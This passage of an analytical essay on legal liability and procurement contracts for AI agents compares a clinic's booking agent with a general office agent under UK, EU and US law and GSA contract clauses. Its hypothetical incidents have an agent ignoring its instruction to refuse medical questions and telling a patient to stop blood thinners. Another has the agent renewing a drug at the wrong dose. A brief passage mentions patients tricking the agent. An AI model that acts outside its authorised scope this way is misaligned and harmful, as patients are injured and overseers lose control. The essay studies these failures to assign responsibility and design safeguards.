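Britain has gone further for cars by shifting responsibility through statute. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated places and circumstances, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how it drives. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat generally can't be convicted of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still take over when the vehicle gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In 2025 the government said it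 aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or the driver caused the crash.

An equivalent for agents would need several things that don't exist yet. A regulator would have to approve a specific scope and be able to withdraw that approval. One company would have to accept responsibility for everything the agent did within that scope. A log would have to record when the agent was in control and when a person was, and each handover would have to give that person enough time to act. Passing a patient's message to a reception desk that is closed for the night would not count as a handover. An insurer would have to pay victims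 before the companies settled who was to blame.

The clinic's booking agent could fit such a scheme, but the office agent could fit it only for common tasks that have their own scope statements. For either agent, copying only the driver's immunity would be a mistake, because that immunity applies to criminal offences and an injured patient mainly needs compensation.

### Three incidents with the booking agent

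Suppose a heart patient asks for an appointment on 3 March, the agent records 3 May, and the patient has a heart attack in April. In the EU, the software firm would probably have to pay compensation, because the wrong date is an obvious malfunction and delayed treatment typically causes this kind of harm. The same error at a dental clinic might not make the agent defective, because the law protects people's safety and does not guarantee that a product works well. If the heart patient had approved a message showing the May date, a court could reduce the award.

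In the US, the patient would have to show that better testing or a safer design would have prevented the error. The clinic could also be negligent if it knew about earlier wrong bookings and did nothing. The clinic would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that the agent acted outside its scope, because the agent's job was to book appointments.

**The agent gives medical advice.** The software firm has told the agent to refuse medical questions, but sells it without a check on its replies. The agent tells a patient to stop taking blood thinners, and the patient has a stroke. The instruction gives the firm little protection, because it shows that the firm foresaw the danger and the firm could have added a check at little cost. In the EU, the firm would probably be strictly liable unless a court treated the advice as mere information.

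The clinic could also be liable. Patients reasonably expect a clinic's own service to be careful about medicines, and *Moffatt* suggests that the clinic is responsible for what it tells them. If the clinic paid, it might recover some of the money from the software firm.

**The clinic connects the agent to prescriptions.** An administrator gives the agent access to the prescription system, and the agent renews a drug at the wrong dose. The scope statement helps the software firm a great deal in this case. The change gives the agent a new purpose and creates a new hazard, so it is probably a substantial modification. The clinic would then count as the manufacturer under the directive, much as it could become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The clinic would probably also be negligent, since it ignored a written limit and apparently did no testing.

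The software firm would lose much of this protection if it had approved the connection or sold it as part of the product. Under the recitals, making a connection technically possible, or failing to prohibit it, is not consent. A patient could still argue that the firm should have foreseen the change and blocked it, but a locked credential and a clear prohibition would give the firm a good answer.

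### The same advice from the office agent

Suppose the office agent's provider has also told it to refuse medical questions. An employee asks whether to stop taking blood thinners before a dental appointment, the agent says yes, and the employee has a stroke.

The employee's claim against the provider is weaker but might still succeed. The provider can foresee that people will ask a general assistant about their health, so the EU directive could still apply. But the public may expect less medical safety from an office tool than from a clinic's booking service. In the US, the provider could argue that limiting the assistant to a fixed list of replies would have made it useless as a product, and that a warning was the only practical precaution.

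The employer would probably pay nothing under ordinary negligence or agency rules, because it never presented the agent as a source of medical advice and the question had nothing to do with the employee's work.

| Incident | Negligence | EU product liability | Agency law, or *Moffatt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent books the wrong month | Software firm or clinic, if careless | Software firm | Clinic |
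| Booking agent gives medical advice | Software firm, perhaps the clinic too | Software firm, unless advice is only information | Clinic |
| Clinic connects the agent to prescriptions | Clinic | Clinic, as manufacturer | Clinic |
| Office agent gives medical advice | Perhaps its provider | Perhaps its provider | Probably nobody |

The booking agent's provider is therefore more exposed to liability than the office agent's, although both agents run on the same model and gave the same answer. This is partly because the narrow agent was easier to restrict and partly because the patient was talking to a clinic. The second reason has little to do with how many tasks the agent performs.

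### Whether a narrow scope should protect the provider

Aguirre's liability proposal would give narrow systems a safe harbour from strict liability, which would reward companies for building limits, but a limit that fails has not protected anyone. The clinic let the agent talk to patients without a receptionist watching because the software firm said the agent would only book appointments. If that promise also reduced the firm's liability, patients would lose both human supervision and part of their compensation.

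The software firm is also best placed to prevent the failure and spread its cost. Herbosch applies this standard economic argument to AI developers. If the agent causes one $2 million injury a year across 1,000 clinics, the firm can cover it by charging each clinic an extra $2,000 a year, while an injured patient can't spread the loss.

The strongest objection to basing liability on an agent's stated scope is that it penalizes developers for being open about their systems' limits. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their systems' risks. A firm that lists forbidden tasks and tests them thoroughly creates evidence for future claimants, while a competitor that promises only a "helpful assistant" creates little. Courts can reduce this problem by judging vague products on their foreseeable uses, as the EU directive requires, and by treating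 thorough tests as evidence of care rather than an admission of fault.

Whether a narrow scope protects the provider should depend on who broke the limit. If the agent breaks it on its own, the failure should count against the provider, and a physically injured patient should not have to prove carelessness. If the clinic removes a limit that the calendar or another system enforced, the provider should normally not be liable for what follows. Because anyone can write a limit into a brochure or a system prompt, a limit that exists only there should give the provider almost no protection.

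Liability is harder to assign when a patient deliberately tricks the agent. The EU directive allows a court to reduce the award when the injured person was partly at fault. That seems right for someone who spent an hour disguising a question about doses, but it would be unfair to a worried patient who asked twice.

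## Writing scope limits into procurement contracts

A contract can settle in advance much of what the clinic and the software firm would otherwise argue about in court. A buyer can also impose limits without waiting for a new law, by refusing to purchase an agent whose supplier won't accept them. Governments have the most power to do this, since one set of standard terms can bind many suppliers.

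### US federal purchasing rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI and replaced a 2024 memorandum, according to JD Supra. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers how they buy it. Both still appeared to be in force in 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, cited them in a draft contract clause early that year, and the OECD added M-25-22 to a policy database in May (*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)*, 2026).

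The strictest duties in M-25-21 depend on use. They apply to "high-impact" AI, broadly meaning AI whose output drives decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must, among other things, ensure human oversight, offer appeals to people affected, and pause any use that falls short of the minimum requirements. These duties would cover a single-purpose tool that decides benefit claims but not a general assistant that drafts meeting notes.

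GSA published drafts of its more specific clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final text at the end of September. The clause is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

The clause treats narrow and general tools the same way. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agentic systems and document tools together. The clause covers all of them if a language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. If a federal clinic bought the booking agent and a federal office bought the general agent, both suppliers would get the same terms, which would override any conflicting parts of their own terms of service.

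Several of the terms would help a buyer keep an agent within its scope. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, and Will describe the main ones:

- **Replacing a model.** The supplier must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- **Harmful changes.** The supplier must report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output worse, within seven days of identifying it.
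- **Testing.** The agency may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it.
- **Logs.** The supplier of an agent must provide a summary of the intermediate steps and data sources that the system records.
- **Suspension.** The agency may stop using the system at any time. The June draft had allowed this only until the supplier fixed performance problems.

The seven-day limit is weak protection when an agent is busy. The booking agent handles about 11,700 requests in a week, and the seven days start only when the supplier notices the change. The testing right is more useful because an agency could use it to test whether an agent stays in scope. The clause mentions tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, but also allows "other factors determined by the Government".

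The agency may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know exactly what that meant (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). A supplier can't show that it has met a standard that neither side can define, and a vague scope statement creates the same problem.

The law firm Baker Botts illustrated a further difficulty for small suppliers with a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for its model provider's compliance, even though it had accepted the provider's terms by clicking a button and could not negotiate them. The final clause calls for "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors but leaves the main supplier responsible. Because a supplier can't control when another company retires a model,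 the clause instead requires it to pass on the provider's notice within five business days.

### The EU's model clauses

The EU has no equivalent that binds public buyers, only voluntary template clauses. A group of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission first published the clauses in 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* consist of a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. The Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is not an official position.

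The choice of version depends on the AI Act's risk categories, so an agent's breadth matters only indirectly. A public hospital could use the light version for the booking agent, but would probably need the full version for an office agent sold for any task if the Commission keeps its draft rule on general-purpose systems.

The light version (European Commission, 2025) defines the AI system by reference to an Annex A, which the buyer and supplier fill in. This suits a narrow agent well, because a hospital could put its scope statement there.

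Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the 2025 update as minor and says the commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. The Oregon State Bar worries that even the light version may be excessive for some uses, such as drafting marketing text that staff will review. Both criticisms seem fair. The templates are a reasonable starting point for a hospital, but it would still have to write the terms that matter most for the booking agent.

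### Buyers that want no limits

Some buyers want a supplier to remove restrictions. The clearest case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

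In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

According to Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), the Pentagon mainly argued that it should not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights.

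Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August, a federal judge in California called Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the judge left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

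In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, GSA expanded a deal that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

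The Pentagon's position has some merit, because an army can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a software company. But allowing "any lawful use" is adequate only if the law already forbids whatever ought to be forbidden, which is doubtful for new technology. It also disregards what the supplier knows about where its model is unreliable.

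GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed similar terms for other agencies. It would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and stopped a system from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The June draft limited the licence to the contract's scope of work, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

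The March wording could have caused trouble for a narrow agent. If a federal clinic bought the booking agent on those terms, the agent's refusal to give medical advice might have looked like one of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clinic could avoid this by writing the refusal into the contract as its own requirement. The draft allowed this, because an agency and a supplier could agree to revise the licence for a particular order.

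### Terms for the booking agent

Suppose a hospital group is buying the booking agent for its clinics. The table lists six draft terms in plain words and shows whether the office agent's supplier could also accept them. The time limits are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to local law.

| Term | Draft wording | Could the office agent's supplier accept it? |
|---|---|---|
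| Scope | The agent will do only what the scope statement in Annex A permits. Annex A overrides any brochure, demonstration or terms of service. | Only for tasks and exclusions that the annex names |
| Changes | The supplier will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, system prompt, tools or permissions. The current version will stay in use until the new one passes the agreed tests. New functions will stay off until the buyer approves them in writing. | Yes for new models and tools, but probably not for every change to the prompt |
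| Test results | The supplier will provide its latest full results, including failures, within five working days of a request. The buyer may also test the agent as its patients use it. | Yes, but the results will cover only a sample of tasks |
| Logs | The buyer may at any time export every message, tool call and calendar change, with the version of the agent that produced it. | Yes |
| Suspension | The buyer may switch the agent off at any time. Fees will stop while it is off because of a fault. | Yes |
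| Indemnity | The supplier will cover the buyer's losses, including patients' claims, when the agent acts outside Annex A, unless a change made by the buyer caused the act. | Only for named exclusions, and up to a limit |

The hospital group could also require a current certificate, but only one that covers the agent described in Annex A.

The supplier's promise to keep the current version running is difficult to keep because the supplier rents its model. Zava notes that Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days. If the booking agent used that version, the supplier could not keep it running into December. The contract should require the supplier to forward such notices within a few days. If no replacement has passed the tests by the retirement date, the agent should be switched off and patients should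 phone reception instead.

An evaluation period is useful only if the buyer has tests to run. Zava points out that OpenAI planned to close its evaluation service on the same day the Claude model retired, so a customer could lose both a model and the means of testing its successor. The hospital group should therefore keep its test messages and marking rules in its own files.

GSA's clause requires suppliers to permanently delete government data at the end of a contract, including any model weights trained on it. A hospital that copies this term should export its logs before the deletion, since a patient may sue years after the contract ends.

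A supplier can easily grant the right to suspend the agent, but the hospital may be afraid to use it because someone would have to answer the agent's roughly 1,700 daily requests while it is off. The group should plan for this before signing, perhaps by keeping a phone line and a simple booking form.

Suppliers will resist the indemnity most. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If the hospital group paid $50,000 a year and a patient won $2 million, the supplier would cover only 2.5% of the award under that limit. The group should ask for a higher limit for injuries and for proof that the supplier has insurance to pay it, because a small firm is unlikely to be able to pay without insurance. Even GSA accepted a cap on liability, limiting what suppliers owe for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause to 25% of the order's value.

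The office agent's supplier can't sensibly offer the full indemnity. It would cover nothing if the annex permitted any office task, and it would be nearly unlimited if the buyer could decide afterwards what was out of scope. The supplier could accept an indemnity for a specific use that the contract excludes, such as screening job applicants.

The other terms are realistic for general agents because GSA's clause already applies similar terms on notice, testing, logs and suspension to both narrow and general agents. But a single clinic may not be able to get them. Zava advises private buyers to borrow the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. A clinic that can only accept a supplier's standard terms could buy through a larger hospital group.

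### How the limits fail after signing

The simplest failure is leaving the scope out of the contract. For example, a salesperson promises a hospital that the agent "only does bookings", and the brochure includes the same claim, but the contract describes "an AI patient communication service". Many contracts also have a clause that replaces all earlier promises, so the hospital may find it hard to enforce the claim in the brochure. A regulator might still use the brochure to classify the agent, but that wouldn't get the hospital its money back.

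Staff can also give the agent new work after the purchase. A clinic manager might add one line to the agent's instructions telling it to ask patients about their symptoms before each visit. The change costs nothing, so the purchasing department never sees it. But it could void the certificate, make the agent high-risk under EU law and release the supplier from its indemnity. An annual inventory like the one M-25-21 requires might not reveal the change for months. The buyer would be safer if it locked the settings, named one person who can approve changes, and compared the live settings with Annex A every month.

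Updates can add abilities that the hospital didn't ask for. The supplier might release a feature that answers common questions about medicines and switch it on for every customer. GSA's seven-day notice might not cover this, because it applies to changes that make a system worse or weaken its safeguards, and the supplier may believe the feature is an improvement. The draft terms above keep every new function off until the hospital approves it. The hospital should still check the calendar's permissions and search the logs for unapproved replies after each update, since the supplier might forget both to announce a feature and to leave it off.
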